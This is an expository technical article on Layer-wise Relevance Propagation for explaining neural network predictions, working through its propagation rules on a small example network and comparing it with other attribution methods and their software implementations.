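# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation: its propagation rules, and how explanation methods for neural networks are compared in shared software

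## What relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a trained neural network. It starts from the output value, such as the network's score for "cat" on one photograph, and passes it backward, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it. The result is called an attribution, and it scores how much each input feature contributed to the chosen output. An attribution drawn over an image is a heatmap. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), for both neural networks and an older family of image classifiers. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Montavon, Samek and Müller credit Landecker and colleagues with an earlier propagation approach for hierarchical networks. LRP works on a finished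 network, so it needs no extra training or pixel-by-pixel labels.

### The network and its score

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each consisting of simple units, the neurons. Neuron *j* takes the activations (output values) $a_i$ of neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds the products and a constant $b_j$, the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the sum:

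$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j)$$

The function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights and biases. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, uses the same arithmetic, except that each neuron takes its inputs only from a small patch and neurons at different positions share weights.

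The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score per class, the logit, and the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so explanations usually start from the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images to maximise a class score.

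Explaining a prediction means finding how much of one output each input feature accounts for, given a fixed network and input. In a linear model, the score is a sum, $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and each term $w_i x_i$ is the contribution of one feature. With weights 3, 1 and −1, inputs 1, 2 and 1, and zero bias, the contributions are 3, 2 and −1 and the score is 4. Practitioners regularly inspect these products to debug linear models (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*). In a deep network, many sums and ReLUs lie between a pixel and the logit, and the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the logit does not split directly into one term per pixel.

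### Dividing the score

Bach and colleagues carried the linear reading into the network one neuron at a time. The quantity that LRP passes backward is relevance, written *R*. At the output neuron it equals the score $f(x)$. Each neuron *j* then divides its relevance among its inputs, and each neuron *i* adds up the shares that arrive from the layer above:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

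If both equations hold everywhere, the total stays the same from the output down to the input features *d*. This property is conservation:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

Montavon and colleagues compare it to current in an electrical circuit, where whatever flows into a junction also flows out.

The simplest division follows each input's signed contribution to the neuron's sum:

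$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has no bias, its three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1, and it holds relevance 8. The contributions sum to 4, so the inputs receive 6, 4 and −2, which add up to 8. With a bias of 1, the sum becomes 5 and the inputs receive 4.8, 3.2 and −1.6. These add up to 6.4, because the bias absorbs the other 1.6. In general, a neuron with relevance $R_j$, bias $b_j$ and sum $z_j$ (including the bias) passes on $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, so a bias of the opposite sign to the sum adds relevance instead of absorbing it.

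Positive relevance at a pixel means evidence for the class, and negative relevance means evidence against it. Relevance can change sign as it passes down through the layers. If the neuron above had held −8, because its activity lowered the class score, its inputs would have received −6, −4 and +2. The third input gets positive relevance because it reduces the activity of a neuron that lowers the class score. Bach and colleagues introduced this reading of the signs for a classifier with its threshold at zero, where a score of zero means complete uncertainty. With many classes, a logit of zero doesn't mean this, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A heatmap for the "cat" logit therefore explains the cat score, but does not by itself explain why the classifier chose "cat" over "dog".

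Conservation alone does not determine how a neuron should divide its relevance. Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample that divides a linear model's score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For contributions of 3, 2 and −1, this gives about 2, 1.33 and 0.67. The total is still 4, but the third input gets positive relevance even though it lowered the score. Bach and colleagues therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints, which different algorithms can satisfy with different results. The formula for dividing relevance, called the propagation rule, is a choice, and later authors proposed many.

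### Parts of a score and sensitivity

The gradient of the score gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly. This sensitivity differs from the feature's contribution to the score, even in a linear model, where a feature with weight 5 and value 0 has a gradient of 5 but contributes 0. For a car detector, Montavon and colleagues associate sensitivity with the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contribution with "what makes this image a car?" LRP is meant to measure contribution, and conservation ties its scores to the size of the output, a constraint that gradients lack.

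In a deep network, the gradient can also vanish even when an input clearly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Moving *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, a problem called saturation. Gradients of deep networks are also noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues fed the image classifier VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient changed much faster than the prediction.

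### The methods used for comparison

Most of the alternatives to LRP respond to one of these difficulties.

The plain gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues colours each pixel by the absolute value of the score's gradient with respect to that pixel. Gradient times Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. A drawback is that the product is always zero where the pixel's value is zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background, which is never highlighted if black is encoded as 0, however well the network recognises it. The method introduced in that paper, also called SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their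 gradients.

Guided Backprop computes the gradient but sets every negative signal to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. This can hide inputs that lower the output.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, compares the input *x* with a baseline *x′*, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line between them. The points on this line are $p(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x$, with *t* running from 0 to 1, and the score of feature *i* is its distance from the baseline times the average gradient on the line:

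$$\Delta_i \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{p(t)} dt, \qquad \Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which also needs a reference input. DeepLIFT calculates the difference between each neuron's activation on the input and on the reference, and propagates these differences backward in one pass.

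The remaining methods alter the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one patch of the image at a time and records the drop in the score. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) switches off random segments of the image, fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and uses the fitted weights as the attribution. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average effect of adding a feature over all possible orders of adding the features. In practice, SHAP estimates this average from a sample of feature combinations.

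A two-input network from the 2017 DeepLIFT paper shows how several of these methods differ. Its output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and both inputs are 1. Either input alone would give the full output of 1, so the gradient is zero, as are Gradient times Input and Guided Backprop. Occlusion also gives zero, because removing one input doesn't change the output. With zeros as the reference, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and exact Shapley values each assign 0.5 to both inputs. LRP's simple proportional division gives zero, even though Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that handle saturation. The hidden neuron's activation is zero, so all the relevance goes to the output's bias. The inputs each get 0.5 only if one redistributes the bias's share equally among each neuron's inputs, a kind of correction that Bach and colleagues allow for.

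### Access and running cost

White-box methods use the network's weights, activations or gradients. Black-box methods only submit inputs and read outputs, so they also work on a model behind an online service. Among white-box methods, Integrated Gradients needs only the gradient, which every deep-learning framework supplies, while LRP needs access to each layer and a rule for every layer type in the network. This is much of the reason libraries such as iNNvestigate exist.

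| Method | Access | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Gradient times Input, Guided Backprop, LRP | white-box | one forward and one backward pass |
| DeepLIFT | white-box | the same, plus a forward pass for the reference |
| SmoothGrad | white-box | one forward and one backward pass per noisy copy |
| Integrated Gradients | white-box | 32 gradient evaluations |
| LIME | black-box | 1,000 forward passes |
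| Occlusion | black-box | 3,136 forward passes |
| SHAP (sampled) | black-box | one forward pass per sampled combination |

The counts for Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion come from worked examples on VGG-16 by Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, and depend on settings. The figure of 3,136 is for patches of 4 by 4 pixels tiling an image of 224 by 224. Alber's printed code uses patches of 8 by 8, which would need 784 passes. Sundararajan and colleagues put Integrated Gradients at 20 to 300 calls, and Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in SmoothGrad's maps beyond 50 copies. SHAP needs sampling because the exact calculation for *d* features takes on the order of $2^d$ passes, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

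Samek and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original LRP paper, timed three methods on two image classifiers. On VGG-16, LRP produced 204.1 explanations per second, Integrated Gradients 5.8 (with 25 evaluations per explanation) and occlusion 2.4. On ResNet-50, the figures were 188.7, 8.7 and 4.0. The difference matters to anyone who wants a heatmap for every image in a large dataset, but the timings don't measure whether the heatmaps are right.

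### Disagreement without an answer key

These methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often met such conflicts. The team then measured disagreement among six methods, which did not include LRP. On an image classifier, the rank correlation between the pixel scores of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LIME and a sampled form of SHAP reached about 0.90, but they scored whole image regions instead of pixels. Because both fit a linear model to the effects of hiding those regions, their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

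Some of the conflict arises because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods use different references or remove features differently, a disagreement between them reflects those choices and not the model. The 2022 results on a table of criminal defendants' records with seven features fit this argument. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input with Integrated Gradients, while pairs that combined a sensitivity method with a contribution method disagreed strongly. On images, though, Krishna and colleagues also found high disagreement among the other pairs of gradient-based methods, so this distinction cannot explain all of the conflict. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that settings within a single method can also change the result, and warns that methods in close agreement can still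 all be wrong.

Known correct explanations would settle such disputes, but usually there are none. Samek and colleagues consider it generally impossible to collect them for a real network, because an expert would already have to understand how the network produces its output. A box drawn around the object is a poor substitute, since a network may rely on the background. Another test removes the pixels rated most relevant and measures how far the network's output score falls, but the score may fall only because the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could tell whether a bad result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method, so they turned to proofs about the methods instead.

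## The propagation rules, and one small network explained by each

Most propagation rules start from the contributions $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to a neuron's sum $z_j$. The rules differ mainly in how they treat contributions of opposite sign. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is enough to show this:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2), \qquad f = h_1 - h_2$$

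For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the hidden neurons have the values 3 and 1, and the output is 2. LRP therefore divides a relevance of 2 between the two inputs.

The input $x_2$ supports this output, since setting it to zero would lower the output to −1. The role of $x_1$ is harder to state. Increasing $x_1$ slightly reduces the output, because it raises $h_1$, which raises the output, but raises $h_2$ twice as fast, which lowers it. But setting $x_1$ to zero leaves the output at 2, because $h_1$ falls to 2 and $h_2$ falls to 0. No single score for $x_1$ is obviously right, and the rules give it different scores.

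### LRP-0 and the epsilon rule

LRP-0 is the name for the simple division by signed contributions described earlier, $R_{i \leftarrow j} = (z_{ij}/z_j) R_j$. At the output, $h_1$ contributes 3 and $h_2$ contributes −1. The sum is 2, so the hidden neurons receive

$$R_{h_1} = \frac{3}{2} \cdot 2 = 3, \qquad R_{h_2} = \frac{-1}{2} \cdot 2 = -1$$

In $h_1$ the inputs contribute 1 and 2, so they receive 1 and 2 from its relevance of 3. In $h_2$ they contribute 2 and −1, which sum to 1, and the relevance to divide is −1:

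$$R_{x_1 \leftarrow h_2} = \frac{2}{1} \cdot (-1) = -2, \qquad R_{x_2 \leftarrow h_2} = \frac{-1}{1} \cdot (-1) = 1$$

Each input then adds up its two shares:

$$R_{x_1} = 1 - 2 = -1, \qquad R_{x_2} = 2 + 1 = 3$$

The total is 2, as conservation requires. Under LRP-0, $x_1$ is evidence against the class, which is consistent with the fact that increasing $x_1$ slightly lowers the class score. Gradient times Input gives the same two numbers, and it generally matches LRP-0 in ReLU networks.

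The neuron $h_2$ also shows the rule's main weakness. It held one unit of (negative) relevance but passed on shares of size 2 and 1, because its contributions partly cancel. The shares grow as the contributions come closer to cancelling completely, so a neuron with contributions of 3 and −2.99 and a relevance of 1 would pass on 300 and −299. In a deep network this can happen at many neurons in every layer. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, report that LRP-0 works well on shallow networks such as LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, but gives overly complex heatmaps on deeper ones. They attribute this to "gradient shattering", the tendency of gradients in deep networks to behave like noise.

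The epsilon rule limits such shares by adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

Here the sign of zero counts as +1. In the example with contributions of 3 and −2.99, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 reduces the shares to about 27.3 and −27.2. They add up to only 0.09, because the stabiliser absorbs the rest. This loss is partly intended. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe the constant as absorbing relevance where contributions are weak or contradict each other.

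With $\varepsilon = 1$, the output neuron of the small network divides by 3 instead of 2 and passes on relevance of 2 and −0.67. In the layer below, $h_1$ passes on three quarters of its relevance and $h_2$ only half, since $h_2$ has the smaller sum. The inputs receive −0.17 and 1.33, a total of 1.17. Above $\varepsilon = 3$, the score of $x_1$ turns positive, because the rule then damps the path through $h_2$ sufficiently more than the path through $h_1$.

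Whether $\varepsilon$ is small depends on the size of the activations in a layer. The default in Zennit, a Python library for LRP, is $10^{-6}$, which gives nearly the same result as LRP-0 for this network. According to Zennit's rule reference, people sometimes choose larger values, so $\varepsilon$ can do more than prevent division by zero. In *core.py*, the file that holds Zennit's shared code, an optional setting multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the typical size of the layer's values, so that the same $\varepsilon$ has a comparable effect in different layers.

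The sign in the denominator also matters, because the $+\varepsilon$ in some formula lists moves a negative sum towards zero. In a ReLU network this can be a problem at the output, where a logit may be negative. A hidden neuron with a negative sum has activation zero, so LRP-0 and the epsilon rule send no relevance to it.

### Rules that favour positive contributions

The gamma rule reduces cancellation by enlarging the positive weights before it divides the relevance:

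$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k (w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)} R_j$$

Here $w^+$ is $\max(0, w)$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the rule favours positive contributions. The rule reduces to LRP-0 when $\gamma = 0$. With $\gamma = 1$, every positive weight doubles, so the contributions to $h_2$ become 4 and −1 instead of 2 and −1. For each unit of relevance, $h_2$ then passes on 1.33 and −0.33, where LRP-0 passed on 2 and −1. The shares are smaller in magnitude but still sum to one.

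This form of the rule is safe only for inputs that are zero or positive, such as ReLU activations. A negative input with a positive weight makes a negative contribution, which the formula would enlarge even though the rule is meant to favour positive contributions. Zennit therefore implements a generalised version that also accepts negative inputs and gives the same result as the original when no inputs are negative.

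As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the negative contributions lose all influence. The result is the z-plus rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} R_j$$

In the small network, only $h_1$ makes a positive contribution to the output, so it receives everything:

$$R_{h_1} = \frac{3}{3} \cdot 2 = 2, \qquad R_{h_2} = 0$$

The inputs contribute 1 and 2 to $h_1$, and $h_2$ has no relevance to pass on:

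$$R_{x_1} = \frac{1}{3} \cdot 2 = 0.67, \qquad R_{x_2} = \frac{2}{3} \cdot 2 = 1.33$$

The total is again 2, but $x_1$ now counts as evidence for the class because the rule leaves out the path through which $x_1$ lowers the output. When the output is positive, z-plus never gives an input a negative score.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that z-plus has the advantage of having no parameter to set. Its shares never exceed the relevance being divided, so cancellation cannot inflate them. However, z-plus ignores negative weights, which networks often use to distinguish between classes. Suppose the small network had another class with the score $h_1 - 0.5h_2$, which is 2.5 for the same inputs. Applied throughout, z-plus would give the two inputs 0.83 and 1.67, the same one-to-two split as for the original class. LRP-0 would give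 them 0 and 2.5, compared with −1 and 3 for the original class. Kohlbrenner and colleagues observed the same effect on photographs, where rules that separate positive from negative contributions produce visually pleasing heatmaps but tend to highlight the same features whichever class is being explained.

A negative output causes another problem. For a class with the score $h_2 - h_1$, the output is −2. Only $h_2$ contributes positively, so z-plus assigns it all of the −2, which then passes to $x_1$. The only neuron that raises the score thus receives negative relevance, and $x_2$, which lowers the score through both hidden neurons, receives none. LRP-0 assigns a relevance of 1 to $x_1$ and −3 to $x_2$, with the expected signs. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that a negative logit may invert the sign of every relevance score in this way.

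Montavon and colleagues write the formula with $a_i w_{ij}^+$ in place of $z_{ij}^+$. The two are equal when all inputs are zero or positive, but an input of −1 with a weight of −2 contributes +2, which $z_{ij}^+$ includes and $a_i w_{ij}^+$ leaves out. The difference matters for normalised pixels, many of which are negative.

The alpha-beta rule of Bach and colleagues brings the negative contributions back, but divides relevance over them separately:

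$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \quad \beta \geq 0$$

Here $z^-$ is $\min(0, z)$. The positive contributions share $\alpha R_j$ and the negative ones share $-\beta R_j$, so together they receive $R_j$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, this is the z-plus rule. The other common setting is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. According to Montavon and colleagues, a $\beta$ above zero makes heatmaps sparser. They found that alpha 2 beta 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, while alpha 1 beta 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

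The literature uses two sign conventions for this rule. Bach and colleagues, and later Kohlbrenner and colleagues, write a plus sign between the two terms and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so "alpha 2" means $\beta = -1$. Bach and colleagues also give the example $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$. Under their formula, these values assign positive relevance to inputs that reduce a neuron's activity, which contradicts their own interpretation of the signs. Zennit's documentation mixes the two conventions. It lists an error for values that do not sum to one but gives defaults of 2 and 1, which fit the other convention.

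### When a neuron has no negative inputs

Alpha-beta conserves relevance only if the neuron has both positive and negative contributions. At the output of the small network it does, and with alpha 2 beta 1 the hidden neurons receive

$$R_{h_1} = 2 \cdot 2 = 4, \qquad R_{h_2} = -1 \cdot 2 = -2$$

In $h_2$, the positive contribution comes from $x_1$, which receives $2 \cdot (-2) = -4$, and the negative contribution comes from $x_2$, which receives $-1 \cdot (-2) = 2$. These add up to −2, the relevance of $h_2$. But both contributions to $h_1$ are positive, so the negative term of the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

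Zennit's *core.py* replaces a zero denominator with $10^{-6}$. The numerator is still zero, so the negative term vanishes, and $h_1$ passes on twice its relevance, 8 instead of 4. The inputs receive 2.67 and 5.33 from $h_1$, and their final scores are −1.33 and 7.33. The total is 6, three times the output. The Python library tdhook, whose LRP code derives partly from Zennit's, treats a zero denominator the same way. A library could restore conservation by making such a neuron pass on exactly the relevance it received, which would give scores of −2.67 and 4.67.

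Heatmaps can hide this inflation. Bach and colleagues divide all the scores in a heatmap by the largest absolute score before colouring it, which removes any information about the total. To see the inflation, one has to add up the raw relevance scores and compare the sum with the logit.

Neurons with almost no negative input are also a problem. If $h_1$ had a third input with a contribution of −0.001, that input would receive the entire negative share, about −4. That is larger in magnitude than the 2.67 that $x_1$ gets from the same neuron for a contribution a thousand times as large. If the third contribution rose to zero, its relevance would jump from about −4 to zero.

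*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that the alpha-beta rule with a non-zero beta was quite unstable when inputs or weights contained zeros. Zeros were common in both, because the network encodes categories as rows of zeros with a single one and training pushes many weights to zero. The paper instead used a rule "stabilised" with an epsilon of $10^{-16}$. Its printed formula includes only positive contributions, so it is the z-plus rule with a stabiliser, not the epsilon rule of Bach and colleagues, which shows that a rule's name alone does not reliably identify the formula used.

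In a convolutional layer with hundreds of inputs per neuron, most neurons probably have contributions of both signs, so the inflation should be milder than in a network with two inputs. An average pooling layer after a ReLU, however, takes the mean of non-negative values, so it has no negative contributions, and alpha 2 beta 1 would double the relevance at each such layer.

### The same score under five rules

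The table gives the scores when one rule applies to both layers. The alpha-beta row assumes Zennit's treatment of the zero denominator.

| Rule in both layers | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2 |
| z-plus | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | −1.33 | 7.33 | 6 |

All five rules give $x_2$ the higher score, but they differ on whether $x_1$ supports the class. Changing $\gamma$ within the gamma rule can also reverse the sign of $x_1$'s score. The score is −0.30 at $\gamma = 0.25$, which is the default in both Zennit and Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation for an LRP library in Julia. It crosses zero at $\gamma = 0.5$ and reaches 0.27 at $\gamma = 1$. Someone who reads a negative score as "the network counted this feature against the class" would therefore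 reach opposite conclusions about the same prediction depending on $\gamma$, which many published heatmaps do not display.

LRP-0, gamma and z-plus all conserve the total relevance of 2 but disagree on the sign of $x_1$'s relevance. The epsilon rule loses some relevance but agrees with LRP-0 on that sign. A correct total therefore shows only that no relevance was lost or added during propagation.

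### Rules for the input layer

The layer next to the pixels needs separate treatment because pixel values, unlike ReLU activations, can be negative, and software usually normalises images so that many of them are. A pixel value of zero can also represent part of an object, whereas an activation of zero means that the neuron is inactive. LRP-0 assigns no relevance to a pixel with the value zero, just as Gradient times Input assigns none to a black ball encoded as zeros.

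The flat rule ignores both values and weights. It gives each of the $n_j$ inputs of neuron *j* the same share:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{n_j} R_j$$

In a convolutional layer, this spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its receptive field, the patch of the layer below that feeds into it. The heatmap is smoother and coarser, and doesn't depend on how bright the pixels are, but even an input with weight zero receives relevance. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that under some LRP rules a feature can have a nonzero score even though the model's output doesn't depend on it.

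Kohlbrenner and colleagues consider the flat rule unsuitable for fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from all neurons in the layer below. In the small network, for example, both inputs feed both hidden neurons, so the rule gives each input half of the total relevance, whatever the weights.

The w-squared rule uses the weights but not the input values:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_k w_{kj}^2} R_j$$

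Montavon and colleagues list the w²-rule for inputs that can take any real value. The rule gives no relevance along a connection with weight zero, but it divides a neuron's relevance in the same proportions for every image, so an input can score highly even when its value is zero.

The box rule, also written $z^{\mathcal{B}}$, is for inputs with known limits, such as pixels. It replaces each contribution with a term $q_{ij}$, which depends on the lowest possible value $l_i$ and the highest $h_i$ of the input:

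$$q_{ij} = w_{ij}^+ (x_i - l_i) + w_{ij}^- (x_i - h_i), \qquad R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_k q_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $w^- = \min(0, w)$. The numerator $q_{ij}$ is $w_{ij}(x_i - l_i)$ for a positive weight and $|w_{ij}|(h_i - x_i)$ for a negative one, so it is never below zero. It grows with the pixel's distance from the value that would reduce the neuron's activity the most, which is the darkest value for a positive weight and the brightest for a negative one. A black pixel can therefore receive relevance when its weight is negative.

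Montavon and colleagues state the rule for limits with $l_i \leq 0 \leq h_i$. The limits have to match the numbers that enter the network. For raw images scaled between 0 and 1, these are 0 and 1, but according to Zennit's documentation, normalisation shifts them, usually by a different amount for each colour channel.

In the next table, the output layer uses LRP-0 and only the lower layer's rule changes, so the hidden neurons always start with relevances of 3 and −1.

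| Rule in the lower layer | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | −0.33 | 2.33 | 2 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| z-plus | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| w-squared | 0.56 | 1.44 | 2 |
| Box, limits 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All of these numbers come from the two hidden neurons. Under the w-squared rule, $h_1$ has equal weights, so it gives each input a relevance of 1.5, while $h_2$ has squared weights of 4 and 0.25, so it passes −0.94 to $x_1$ and −0.06 to $x_2$. Under the box rule, $h_1$ gives 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. In $h_2$, $x_2$ has a negative weight and is already at its upper limit of 2, so its numerator is zero and $x_1$ receives all of the −1.

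The zero for $x_1$ under z-plus and the box rule happens to match the effect of removing $x_1$, but the box rule's zero depends on the limits. With limits of 0 and 3, the box rule gives 0.2 and 1.8. With −3 and 3, it gives 0.39 and 1.61. Wrong limits do not produce an error message or an incorrect total, so they are easy to miss.

### Biases, pooling and normalisation

Real networks have biases, and the rules treat them differently. In LRP-0, epsilon and gamma, the bias stays in the denominator and so absorbs or adds relevance. In the alpha-beta rule as Bach and colleagues define it, a positive bias joins the positive contributions and a negative bias the negative ones. Under z-plus, therefore, only positive biases absorb relevance. A neuron with positive contributions totalling 3 and a bias of 1 passes on three quarters of its relevance, and with a bias of −1 it passes on all of it. The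 flat and w-squared rules leave the bias out. Julia-XAI's formula for the box rule includes it, but the bias terms cancel.

Montavon and colleagues advise forcing biases to be zero or negative during training, but this is of little use for explaining a network that is already trained. Their sample code for z-plus sets the biases to zero during the backward pass, and Zennit offers this as an option. All the relevance then reaches the inputs, including the part that came from the biases.

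Leaving the bias out of the denominator is harmless for z-plus, but it can reverse signs for LRP-0. Take a neuron with relevance 1, whose contributions of 1 and −1.5 and bias of 1 sum to 0.5. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs receive 2 and −3, and the bias receives 2. Without it, the denominator is −0.5 and the inputs receive −2 and 3. Their relevance now sums to 1, matching the neuron's, but the input with the positive contribution receives negative relevance.

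Pooling layers shrink an image representation by summarising small groups of activations. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each group, and there are two conventions for handling it. Bach and colleagues send all the relevance to that activation, a winner-take-all scheme that Samek and colleagues also describe. Montavon and colleagues instead recommend dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations, as if the layer computed an average.

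If a relevance of 6 is distributed among activations of 3, 2 and 1, winner-take-all assigns them 6, 0 and 0, while the proportional rule assigns them 3, 2 and 1. Winner-take-all matches the layer's computation, since the smaller activations had no influence on the output. But if two activations are nearly equal, a tiny change in the image can move all the relevance from one position to the other. Montavon and colleagues prefer the proportional rule because it avoids such jumps.

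Batch normalisation rescales and shifts a network's internal values using statistics collected during training. After training, it turns each sum $z$ into $s(z - \mu) + t$, where $s$, $\mu$ and $t$ are fixed. Replacing the preceding layer's weights $w_{ij}$ with $s w_{ij}$ and its biases $b_j$ with $s(b_j - \mu) + t$ therefore merges the two layers into one. Rewriting a network into an equivalent form to which the rules apply is called canonisation. It leaves the predictions unchanged but can change the heatmap. Under LRP-0, the merged and unmerged versions give the same relevance because the intermediate sum cancels. Under z-plus they can differ, because a negative $s$ turns positive contributions into negative ones.

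### Composites

Early applications of LRP used a single rule throughout the network. A composite assigns different rules to different layers, so that each rule is used where its side effects matter least. Kohlbrenner and colleagues described this in 2019 as a best practice that had emerged without being formally proposed. The pattern they found uses LRP-0 or the epsilon rule with a very small $\varepsilon$ in the fully connected layers near the output, alpha-beta with alpha 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers, and the flat or box rule at the input.

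Near the output, the network combines features that count for and against each class, so the rule there has to account for negative weights. It must also handle a negative logit. LRP-0 does both, and a few layers of it don't produce much noise. In the small network, with LRP-0 at the output and z-plus below, the class $h_1 - h_2$ gets scores of 0 and 2, and the class $h_1 - 0.5h_2$ gets 0.5 and 2. The split now depends on the class, which it did not when z-plus ran in both layers.

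The large cancelling shares of LRP-0 accumulate across the many convolutional layers. Gamma and z-plus keep these shares small. By the time relevance reaches these layers, its distribution over the hidden neurons already carries the information about the class, so the positive bias of the two rules does less harm. The bias is still visible in the second table above, where $x_1$ scores −1 with LRP-0 in the lower layer and 0 with z-plus.

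The rule at the input is designed for pixels, and it can also control how coarse the heatmap is. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show this on a photograph of a dog and a cat, using VGG-16. When LRP-0, alpha-beta, Guided Backprop and PatternAttribution were each applied to the whole network, each highlighted much the same areas for "Bernese mountain dog" as for "tiger cat". The composites separated the two animals. Without the flat rule, the heatmap picked out fine local features such as fur patterns. Using the flat rule in the three lowest convolutional layers made the heatmap coarser, and using it in all convolutional and pooling layers left only the rough location of each animal. Fine detail in a heatmap, or its absence, may therefore come from the composite rather than the network.

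Software now offers such composites built in. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes Zennit's EpsilonGammaBox, which uses epsilon in fully connected layers, gamma in convolutional layers and the box rule in the first convolutional layer. The documentation of Zennit and Julia-XAI divides the hidden layers more finely, with LRP-0 in the upper layers, epsilon in the middle and gamma or alpha-beta in the lower ones. Sarpong and Commey instead place gamma in the upper layers. Since gamma weakens the negative evidence that distinguishes classes, the reasons for using composites support placing it in the lower layers.

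These recipes come from image classifiers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* cites several studies in which the epsilon rule worked well by itself for language models, and finds alpha-beta and gamma better suited to convolutional layers in vision. A composite is therefore based partly on experience with particular kinds of network and may not carry over to other kinds.

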